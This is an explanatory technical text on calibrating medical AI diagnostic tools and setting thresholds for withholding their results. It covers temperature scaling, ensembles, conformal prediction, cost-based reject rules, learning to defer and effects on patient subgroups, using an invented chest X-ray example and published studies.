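A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Nine in ten of the results it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. For the X-ray tool, a score of 0.97 means 97% confidence in "pneumothorax", and a score of 0.03 means 97% confidence in "no pneumothorax".

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts results into bands by confidence and finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of results that are right. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the results:

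ECE = sum over bands of (films in band / all films) × |share right − average confidence|

The next table applies this to an invented test of 1,000 films.

| Confidence | Films | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 27 (54%) | 6 points | 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 108 (72%) | 8 points | 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 |
| 90–100% | 800 | 98% | 776 (97%) | 1 point | 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 |

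The expected calibration error (ECE) is good, at 0.023, but 24 of the 89 wrong results have a confidence above 90%. A gate that withheld only results below 90% would release all 24. Perfect calibration would reduce that number only to 16, because even results at 98% confidence should be wrong 2% of the time.

A well-calibrated model can also be useless for deciding which results to withhold. If the X-ray tool gave every film a score of 0.02, its 98% confidence in "no pneumothorax" would match how often it was right, but the gate couldn't use the scores to pick out the doubtful films.

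Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. The developer leaves the trained network unchanged and runs it on a separate set of films with known answers. A single number, the temperature T, then divides every logit before the formula turns it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer tries different values of the temperature T and keeps the one whose scores best fit the known answers, as judged by a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Values above 1 make the scores less extreme, and values below 1 make them more extreme. For example, a logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95 at T = 1, 0.82 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.8.

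For a tool with two possible results, temperature scaling doesn't change which result scores higher or how films rank by confidence, so a gate that withholds the least confident 10% of films will withhold the same films before and after scaling. Scaling does not find any more errors, but it makes the confidence score a better estimate of the chance that a result is correct, which helps a team set a cut-off.

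### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A single score does not show how much it depends on chance in training, so a developer can train an ensemble of several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Each network scores the new film, and the software calculates the average and spread of the scores.

Suppose five networks score one film 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55. The average is 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. On another film, all five give 0.55. The averages are identical, but the first film's score depends heavily on which network is used.

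Monte Carlo dropout obtains a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, often about a third, at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any one unit. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same film perhaps 50 times with different units switched off, and calculate the average and spread of the 50 scores. This avoids training several networks, but each film takes longer to process.

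Both methods find many errors and miss others. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* applied Monte Carlo dropout to software that outlines disease on MRI scans. On scans from outside the development data, the software mislabelled 2.1% of pixels in the least uncertain third and 18.4% in the most uncertain third. The chosen threshold identified 84.3% of unreliable outlines, so about one in six passed.

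Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, tested the method on blood and genetic markers. The network made 10 errors on 150 test records. Six were in the most uncertain third and three were in the least uncertain third, where a gate that withholds uncertain results would be least likely to catch them. Ten errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers could not establish whether the records came from real patients.

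It is less clear how well these methods work on unfamiliar data. Kompa and colleagues say both methods give good uncertainty estimates on such data. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites the same benchmark as evidence that their calibration gets significantly worse. The two papers can both be right if these methods deteriorate less than the alternatives. How much the methods deteriorate matters more to a manufacturer than how they rank against the alternatives.

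### Doubt about the model and doubt about the case

The two films that averaged 0.55 illustrate different kinds of uncertainty. When the networks disagree about a film, they have probably not learned enough about films like it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more training data can reduce it. When all the networks give 0.55, the film itself may be ambiguous, for example because the line at the edge of the lung could be a skin fold or a small collapse. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and further training on similar films will not remove it.

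Collecting more training data takes too long to help the current patient. If the doubt comes from an unfamiliar type of image, another test that the model or the staff can interpret reliably may resolve it. If the finding is borderline by nature, such as a collapse so small that radiologists disagree about it, a clinician has to weigh it against the patient's symptoms.

The boundary between the two depends on the imaging test. A line that is ambiguous on an X-ray may be obvious on a CT scan, so "irreducible" means irreducible from the kind of image used. Equal scores do not prove that a case is ambiguous, because networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps in what they learned.

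*Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) gives an example of inherent doubt. The researchers examined cases that their model had classified correctly but with low confidence. Many lay close to the cut-off between patients who respond to treatment and those who do not, so a small difference in measurement could have changed the correct answer. Closeness to the cut-off did not fully explain the model's confident mistakes, which the researchers treated as possible model failures.

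### Agreement between independent models

Cardoso and colleagues also suggest giving the same image to several independent models and checking whether their results agree. The networks in an ensemble are poor candidates because they share their training data. A better second model would come from another developer and be trained on films from other hospitals.

The benefit of requiring two models to agree before releasing a result depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each model misses 12 of the year's 200 collapsed lungs. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same patient less than once a year on average (200 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.72). But a skin fold or a very small collapse is likely to mislead both. If they share 8 of their 12 misses, both will report "no pneumothorax" for eight patients with a collapsed lung, and the gate will release all eight results.

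False alarms add to the number of films that someone has to read under this check. If each model wrongly flags 9.2% of the 9,800 films without a collapsed lung, and these mistakes are independent, the models will disagree on about 1,640 of those films a year. A second model is useful because its mistakes are independent, but this also makes the models disagree more often.

### Conformal prediction

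Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones. It guarantees that, on average, the set will contain the correct diagnosis in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. Researchers call this share "coverage", which here does not mean the share of cases for which a device releases a result.

The developer starts with a calibration set, which is a group of films with known answers that played no part in training. Suppose there are 99 of them:

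1. For each film, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct result. A high number means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest. Suppose this is 0.70.
3. For a new film, it includes every result for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most 0.70. In other words, it includes any result with a probability of at least 0.30.

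A film with a score of 0.95 gets the set {pneumothorax}. A film with a score of 0.55 gets both results, because their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. A gate that withholds every film with two results would therefore withhold films with scores from 0.30 to 0.70.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the new film and the calibration films were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new film's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the correct result. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

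A new hospital can break exchangeability if its machines, its patients or the share of patients with the disease differ. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others. The guarantee failed on the new slides, and also when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

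*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease risk models that gave each patient a set of possible answers, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. On a different population, the sets contained the right answer only 22% to 25% of the time. One model's sets each held a single answer, so its output looked decisive even though it was wrong about three times in four. The paper suggests treating such a drop as a warning that a model is operating outside its valid range, but detecting the drop requires the true diagnoses for a sample of patients.

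The guarantee can also hold for a hospital as a whole but fail for the patients with the most dangerous conditions. With 95% coverage, the sets for 500 of the 10,000 films may omit the correct result, and those 500 could include all 200 collapsed lungs. Mehrtens and colleagues saw a milder version of this in skin images, where coverage met the target overall but fell below it for melanoma and exceeded it for harmless moles. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also found that standard conformal prediction met its overall target but gave several clinically important groups lower coverage.

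*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several repairs, including calibrating separately within fixed groups and giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble those at the new site. Separate calibration requires enough cases in each group, and the X-ray hospital would need about six months to collect 100 films of collapsed lungs. If another check removes films first, the developer should calibrate only on films that pass it. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) shows that the guarantee can then hold for accepted films if they still come from the intended population.

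Conformal prediction is a weak basis for deciding which results to release. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool with two possible results could achieve 90% coverage by giving both results for 90% of cases and a single wrong result for the other 10%. A gate that released only single results would then release only errors. This case is extreme, and single results are usually more accurate than the rest, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure that they are. Methods that directly control the error rate among released results suit a gate better.

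### Confident errors

All the confidence checks can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. A gate that releases every result with at least 90% confidence also releases the wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 95% catches the errors between 90% and 95%, but it also withholds many correct results and still releases the errors at 95% or above. Temperature scaling does not change which errors have the most extreme scores. Ensembles and dropout help only when the scores vary between versions of the network, and they may not vary if every version has learned the same misleading pattern.

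In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied networks similar to the invented tool. They trained two networks to find collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs on films from one hospital system, then tested them on about 1,800 films from another. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC (the chance that a film with the disease scores higher than one without) fell from 0.91 to 0.84 for one network and from 0.94 to 0.81 for the other, which reversed their ranking.

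Average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 70% to 83% across the two networks and two diseases. Temperature scaling raised it in all four combinations, to between 74% and 86%. The scaling was fitted on films from the original hospital, where the networks' confidence had been too low, so it made their scores more extreme. The fitted temperatures are uncertain because that set had only 202 films, and automatic labelling of the test films may have made some correct answers look like errors.

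A low ECE did not rule out confident errors. The network with the highest average confidence on its errors, 83%, had an ECE of only 0.022 for collapsed lungs. A manufacturer that reported only the ECE could describe this network as well calibrated at the new hospital.

The average does not show how many errors would pass a strict gate. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 films that one of the networks had scored at 0.9 or higher for the disease. Eighteen showed a collapsed lung and eight did not. If these were the only films with such high scores, 31% of the network's strongest positive results were wrong, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong at most 10% of the time. Heat maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 correct cases and in all eight false alarms. The network may have made these errors because it had learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear at the first hospital.

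Unfamiliar images can even raise a classifier's confidence. Gutbrod and colleagues studied a classifier that names surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument as a "grasper", its average confidence score was 79% on familiar video. On video of robotic operations on pigs' kidneys, with different instruments, the average rose to 94%. A gate based on this score would have been more likely to release the "grasper" results from the unfamiliar video than those from the familiar video.

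Poor image quality can make both a model and its uncertainty signal less reliable. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added noise and blur to images before a model outlined structures in them. Under the strongest distortion, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.76 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. The probability that the signal rated a wrong pixel as more uncertain than a correct one fell from 77% to 66%. The signal was still better than chance, but so many pixels were wrong that withholding the most uncertain ones helped little. An input check for blur would have been more useful.

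*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that withholding the least confident 10% of results improved accuracy on clean images. The benefit shrank to zero as the images became less familiar, and for the most overconfident models, withholding made accuracy worse. The same calculation applies in a hospital. If a model's errors are confident, a confidence gate withholds mostly correct results and creates work for staff without protecting patients.

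The best defence against confident errors is to add checks that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as input checks, feature distances and a second model trained on different data. Each of these also misses some errors. A sharp, ordinary-looking film with a skin fold could pass them all, so the risk analysis should assume that some confident errors will reach the doctor.

### Confidence in language models

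Language models can suggest a diagnosis from a written description or, in some cases, an image. A gate can use the model's stated confidence, compare its answers when the same question is repeated, or rely on the model to decline to answer. Most tests use exam questions, which are tidier than patients' records.

A model's stated confidence may be a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 81% and an expected calibration error of 0.04. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was right half the time, but its average stated confidence was 99%. Warnings that the information might be incomplete hardly changed the figures for either model.

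The researchers then removed the correct answer from each question and added the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and in another 19% of cases it gave a wrong answer with high confidence. GPT-4o, which was less well calibrated on the ordinary questions, chose it 38% of the time. Good calibration on ordinary questions therefore did not predict whether a model would decline to answer. The test is harsh, because each question still contained enough information to identify the missing answer, and a model might reasonably have picked the closest alternative. The test also included no model newer than GPT-5.

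Models that read images can be even more overconfident. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) asked six models simple questions about brain MRI slices, such as whether a tumour was visible. Depending on the model, between 33% and 46% of all answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The most accurate model was right 67% of the time and had the highest average confidence when wrong, 97%. These were small models looking at single slices, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the strongest systems would be wrong. But the results show that a more accurate model can be more confident in its wrong answers, which makes them harder to detect.

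Some systems also expose the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which can differ greatly from its stated confidence. In the test without correct answers, LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probabilities it assigned to its answers averaged 28%. Neither measure is reliably better. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) found that some methods based on stated confidence did better on two sets of medical consultations but much worse on exam questions.

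Comparing a model's repeated answers, like comparing the outputs of an ensemble, cannot reveal an error that all the answers share. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a model answer each exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably make fewer errors.

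To find such errors, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons behind the eight answers. They also had the system search for evidence against the agreed answer and then answer again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time and correct ones 3% to 6%. Using both signals, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous exam questions with an error rate of 9%, down from 13.4%, but it had to withhold its answers to the rest.

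Developers can also train a model to decline when it lacks information. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed important details from medical questions, gave models the option to decline and asked human reviewers when declining was appropriate. The reviewers favoured declining in 78% of cases. One model declined in only 13% of those cases, and 71% of its refusals were appropriate. These percentages match a sample of 49 cases in which the model declined seven times, five of them appropriately. Random refusals would have been appropriate about as often, since 78% of the cases called for declining. In a separate comparison, making models reason at length before answering slightly improved their accuracy but made them decline less often.

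A manufacturer should treat a model's refusal to answer as a reason to withhold the result. Because the model may also answer without enough information, the gate should separately check that essential facts, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results, are present before the case is sent to the model.

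## Setting the threshold for withholding

Once a gate has a score for each film, the team has to decide how doubtful a result must be before the gate withholds it. A strict threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves staff with more films to read.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases for which the device releases a result, and released-case error is the error rate among those results. A risk-coverage curve plots released-case error against coverage. To draw one, the team runs the model on test films with known answers and ranks the films by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest. It then calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, up to all the films.

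The table shows four points on an invented curve for the X-ray tool. Without a gate, this version of the tool misses 20 of the year's 200 collapsed lungs and raises about 900 false alarms.

| Coverage | Films released | Misses | False alarms | Released-case error | Collapsed lungs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 | 900 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 8 | 640 | 7.2% | 50 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 4 | 300 | 4.1% | 80 |
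| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 75 | 1.5% | 120 |

The steepness of the curve shows how much staff gain from reading more films. Lowering coverage from 100% to 90% withholds 1,000 films, 272 of which the tool got wrong. Lowering it from 75% to 50% withholds another 2,500 films but removes only 227 errors, so staff would read about ten films the tool got right for each one it got wrong. If the curve is flat, the confidence score does not separate right results from wrong ones. If the error rises as coverage falls, the gate is withholding too many correct results.

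Some studies summarise the curve by the area under it. That helps researchers compare models, but it averages over levels of coverage that a hospital would never use. If staff can read only three withheld films a day, the team should compare models at about 90% coverage.

The curve is not enough to set the threshold, because it gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight and does not include what happens to films whose results are withheld.

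### A rule based on costs

A rule based on expected loss takes account of both. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) lists Chow's "reject option", published in 1970, among the works that formalised the trade-off between coverage and error. Under this rule, the gate withholds a result when every available answer has a higher expected loss than handing the case to a clinician.

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a handover 3, while a correct result costs nothing. The units don't matter, because multiplying every cost by ten would leave the thresholds unchanged. If p is the calibrated probability that the film shows a collapsed lung, the expected costs are:

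- releasing "no pneumothorax": 100p
- releasing "pneumothorax": 5(1 − p)
- handing over: 3

Releasing "no" has a lower expected loss than a handover if 100p is less than 3, so p must be below 0.03. Releasing "yes" has a lower expected loss if 5(1 − p) is less than 3, so p must be above 0.40. The gate withholds the result when p is between 0.03 and 0.40. At p = 0.10, for example, the expected loss is 10 for "no", 4.5 for "yes" and 3 for a handover, so a handover is the best choice.

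| Cost of a handover | Release "no" below | Release "yes" above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4.76 or more | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The last row no longer has a band. "No" and "yes" have the same expected cost when 100p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 0.048 and a cost of about 4.76. A handover that costs more than this is never the lowest-cost option, so the tool should give a result for every film and switch from "no" to "yes" at p = 0.048 rather than 0.5.

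The upper threshold is more sensitive to the cost of a handover than the lower one. Raising that cost from 3 to 4 moves the lower threshold by one percentage point but halves the upper one. A team that cannot say whether the cost is 3 or 4 can still set the lower threshold, the one that prevents misses, fairly precisely.

Clinicians can help estimate these harm weights, which nobody can look up. A lower threshold of 0.03 means handing over about 33 films at that level of risk to find one collapsed lung, and emergency doctors can say whether that seems reasonable. They should also question the weight of 5 for a false alarm, which may be fair if doctors confirm the finding before they act but is too low if they often put a drain into a healthy lung.

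The rule also requires true probabilities, not raw scores. In the earlier calibration example, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 16% chance of disease at this hospital, so the film belongs in the withheld band.

### Why a single confidence cut-off is wrong

Many gates use one cut-off for both results, for example releasing any result with at least 90% confidence. That gate withholds results for films with p between 0.10 and 0.90. It releases a "no" at p = 0.08, where the expected loss is 8, compared with 3 for a handover. It also withholds a "yes" at p = 0.60, even though releasing it would have an expected loss of only 2.

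Changing the cut-off does not solve this. A 97% cut-off makes "no" results as safe as the cost rule requires, but it also withholds every film with p between 0.40 and 0.97, which the tool should have reported as positive. The gate described at the start, which withheld scores between 0.3 and 0.7, does not make "no" results safe enough. If its scores were calibrated, it would report no pneumothorax when the chance of one was 29%.

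A symmetric cut-off is correct only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is true of few diagnostic tasks. If each error had a loss of 100 and a handover had a loss of 3, the gate should release any result with at least 97% confidence.

### What accuracy hides in an endoscopy study

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, 2026) tested a gate on images from inside the digestive tract. They trained five networks on a pool of 837 images of one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions, some normal and some showing disease. The gate ranked images by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5 and falls equally towards 0 and 1, so an entropy cut-off is equivalent to a symmetric confidence cut-off.

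Accuracy on the released images rose as coverage fell, from 0.683 at full coverage to 0.727 at 75%, 0.775 at 50% and 0.852 at 25%. The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. At 25% coverage, specificity was 0.985 but sensitivity was only 0.611, so the software missed almost four in ten of the abnormal images it gave a result for. Sensitivity was even lower at full coverage, at 0.417 or 0.461 (the paper gives both figures).

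These figures imply that about 525 of the 1,477 released images were abnormal. The software missed about 204 of these and raised about 14 false alarms. About 18% of its "normal" results were wrong, compared with 4% of its "abnormal" ones. The paper concludes that the method reliably picks out confident normal cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% error rate. Because most of the errors were misses, a stricter cut-off for "normal" results would be more suitable.

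With the costs invented for the X-ray tool, even this most confident quarter of the images would be too risky to release. The 204 misses and 14 false alarms would cost about 14 per released image, while handing over an image would cost 3.

The test was deliberately harsh. When the researchers split the images at random, giving the training and test sets the same mix of resolutions, the most confident 25% of results were all correct. A threshold that looks safe on familiar images may therefore fail at a hospital with different equipment. The results released for the most confident quarter of a group of throat patients were also all correct, but that quarter was about 18 people, too few to rule out an error rate of 15%.

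Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues recommend choosing the coverage that meets a minimum sensitivity on images from the site where clinicians will use the software. A sensitivity target is better than an accuracy target, but a gate can raise sensitivity without improving the model, as it did for the X-ray tool discussed earlier, from 90% to nearly 95%. The team should also count the collapsed lungs the whole process misses, including those a person misses after a handover.

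*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch mammography study that had a better result. The researchers used 41,469 past examinations from 15,522 women, setting their thresholds on half of the women and testing them on the other half. One threshold separated "normal" results from "recall" results, and another set how certain the AI had to be to act alone. Two radiologists read the remaining examinations.

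The AI handled 38% of the examinations alone. The combined process found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and it recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. Cancer was about as common among the examinations the AI handled as among those it passed to the radiologists. The study was retrospective, and its test half contained only about 170 cancers found by screening. Its fallback was also unusually strong, since two radiologists were available for every uncertain case.

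### Learning to defer

The cost rule so far charges 3 for every handover, whoever reads the film. But the reader may also miss the disease. If m is the share of collapsed lungs that the reader misses, the expected cost of a handover becomes:

3 + 100mp

With m at 10%, the gate should release "no" below 0.033 and "yes" above 0.133, so the withheld band is much narrower than before. At 24%, the break-even point in the earlier calculation of misses, the band runs from about 0.04 to 0.07, and above 37% it disappears. When the reader is less reliable, a cautious "yes" from the tool is more attractive because it at least prompts the doctor to look for a collapsed lung.

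This formula still assumes that the reader is equally good at every kind of film. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of films with skin folds and emergency doctors on 40%, while on films with old rib fractures the model is wrong on 10% and the doctors on 2%. A confidence gate would tend to withhold the model's results for films with skin folds and release those for films with fractures, but if all errors are equally harmful, it should do the opposite.

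Learning-to-defer methods try to learn such differences. The developer collects cases with a known diagnosis, the diagnostic model's answer and, ideally, a clinician's answer. A routing model then learns from these cases which ones to leave to the diagnostic model and which to hand over to a clinician.

An early medical version learned when to defer from the model's uncertainty alone. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 networks for each task and fed their probabilities and two measures of uncertainty into another network. That network could answer "yes", "no" or "defer", and a weight in its training controlled how often it deferred. For fluid around the lungs, it reached an F1 score (a summary of accuracy) of 0.96 on released cases while deferring 36% of patients. An earlier method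 that ignored uncertainty had to defer 69% to reach the same score. For a collapsed lung, at an F1 of 0.84, the new method deferred 51% and the older one 75%.

The two methods had the same F1 score for a collapsed lung, 0.84, but sensitivity on the released cases was 85% with the new method and 42% with the older one. A method with 42% sensitivity cannot have an F1 of 0.84 if the score measures how well it finds disease, but it could if the score was calculated for the healthy patients. Anyone who sets a threshold from a summary score should check which errors are included in it.

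Liu and colleagues gave every handover the same penalty because few public datasets include several clinicians' diagnoses. Their method therefore could not learn which cases clinicians diagnose well. They also balanced their data, which made disease far more common than in an emergency department, so the same thresholds would give different handover rates there.

CoDoC, a system from Google's researchers, learned when to rely on a model and when to rely on the clinical workflow. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) reports that, compared with two readers and an arbitrator, CoDoC reduced false positives on British mammograms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, with no change in the rate of missed cancers. This comparison is more useful than one based on accuracy because it holds the miss rate fixed. But Google DeepMind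 (2023) described the settings as hypothetical, so the study did not show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

More recently, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reported that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early liver scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 74% to 92%.

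Evidence from real readers is weaker for the classic method. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A router that chose between them was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone.

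The researchers then added a third option, in which the radiologist reads the film with the AI's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the router sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. The method again did best on two larger datasets, but for those they had to simulate the effect of AI guidance.

The result may not help the X-ray tool much. The router did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, without the film or the AI's output. It had apparently learned which reader to use for each of 14 findings. A tool that looks only for a collapsed lung has one finding, so the same rule would send every film to the same reader. The study also pooled up to ten radiologists into one average reader, whereas a hospital at night may have one junior doctor.

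Readers' performance also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates a radiologist based on a study of fatigue among trainees, whose performance fell during each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. A router trained on the average reader cannot account for this, so the paper tests routers with separate deferral outputs for different times. In the X-ray tool, this design would release more results when doctors were tired. That could reduce misses overall, but the manufacturer would have to validate several thresholds, and a better-staffed night shift might be safer.

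The gate can also affect how well people read films. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three gating methods on chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training films showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods withheld between 38% and 48% of the films with a collapsed lung. At those rates, the invented tool would withhold 76 to 97 of its 200 collapsed lungs, not 50. Doubtful films should include more disease than clear ones, so some concentration of disease among the withheld films is sensible, but it leaves more sick patients dependent on the reader.

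In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies. Those who saw mostly one type did worse on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and doubted their correct answers. Sorting galaxies is very different from reading X-rays, so this is weak evidence about doctors, but it is still a reason to measure m on the mix of films that the gate withholds.

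### Effects on different groups of patients

A threshold that works well on average can make results worse for some patients. Suppose one in ten of the X-ray tool's films comes from a group that was rare in the training data, such as very elderly patients. A less accurate version of the model is often wrong about this group, and its wrong results often have high confidence scores.

| | Films | Error without a gate | Share withheld | Released-case error |
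|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 9,000 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Under-represented group | 1,000 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The gate halves the overall error rate, but it withholds a larger share of the smaller group's results, and those it releases are slightly less reliable than before. It withholds 300 of the group's films but catches only 50 of its 200 errors. The model made the other 150 errors with high confidence, so the gate releases them, and they make up a larger share of the group's released results than the 200 errors did of all its results.

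*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found in tests on five image and language datasets that withholding more results improved average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell. The effect was strongest where models relied on misleading patterns. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, so more of those groups' results are withheld.

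Medical imaging has similar gaps. RSNA reports that in the mammography study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. Two radiologists then read their images, so these women may have lost nothing, but with a weaker fallback the same threshold would have put them at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, notes that studies of chest X-rays have repeatedly found that sensitivity and underdiagnosis differ between groups, and that gaps can be larger for patients who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, such as Black women.

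These differences may not show up in the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) points out that at a fixed threshold, some groups can have more true and false positives while others have fewer of both. The first groups are at risk of overdiagnosis and the second of underdiagnosis.

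Developers can try to fix the problem in training. In the 2020 paper, when models were trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any withholding, the gate improved accuracy for every group. The 2026 paper adds a penalty during training for whichever groups deviate most. On two medical imaging datasets, this reduced the differences in error rates with little effect on the AUROC. Both remedies require access to the model, which a company that buys it from a supplier may not have.

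*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* describes another approach, which adjusts the gate to balance withholding rates across groups. Equal rates can do harm if one group's films are harder to read. In the example, withholding results for only 10% of the smaller group's films would release more wrong results for that group.

If a miss is equally harmful to every patient, the cost rule instead suggests applying the same probability thresholds to everyone, but only if a stated probability of 3% matches an observed frequency of 3% in each group. The team should therefore check calibration by group and correct it where it is wrong. If some groups still have more results withheld, the hospital needs a fallback that serves them equally well.

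Small numbers limit all of these checks. A group with a tenth of the X-ray tool's patients would have only about 20 collapsed lungs a year. Teams can pool data from several hospitals, but they also need to choose which groups to examine. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* (Riad, Denais and colleagues, 2024) reports fairly consistent performance for men and women but large differences between age groups, which a team that checked only sex would have missed.

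### Who should set the threshold

The best recent survey of clinicians' views on this concerned prescribing rather than diagnosis. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and three-quarters were physicians. Only three worked in radiology and three in emergency medicine.

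Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism that hands a case to a clinician when the AI's calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Support for AI issuing new prescriptions without sign-off was 5% or less, so the 67.4% figure does not imply that they would permit AI prescribing with the mechanism. Respondents also rated an AI with uncalibrated escalation as less safe, on average, than one with no escalation. If the confidence values are wrong, a threshold may reassure people without protecting patients.

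Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with mixed membership together received 59.5% of the answers on who should set the threshold, though no single option won a majority. Only 5.3%, or about seven people, would let AI companies set it.

Preferences also depended on the reason for the doubt. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted the AI to show the competing options, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, 46.9% wanted only the data and 36.9% wanted the options. A manufacturer could therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of doubt, and withhold results more readily when a film is unlike the training data than when it is borderline.

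Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets the threshold, which has to meet the acceptability criteria already in its risk management plan. But the manufacturer can get the inputs from people with less stake in the result. An independent panel of clinicians could estimate the relative harm of a miss, a false alarm and a handover, and hospitals could state how many films they can read and how quickly. The manufacturer would then calculate the threshold and record the reasoning. If hospitals can adjust the threshold, they should do so only within a range the manufacturer has tested.

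The order of these steps matters. Suppose the plan for the X-ray tool allows at most 1 in 1,000 released "no pneumothorax" results to be wrong, and the hospital can read at most three withheld films a day. On the invented curve, full coverage exceeds the error limit, with 20 misses among about 8,900 such results. At 75% coverage, the tool withholds almost seven films a day, more than the hospital can read. At 90%, it meets both limits, with 8 misses among about 8,200 results and 2.7 withheld films a day.

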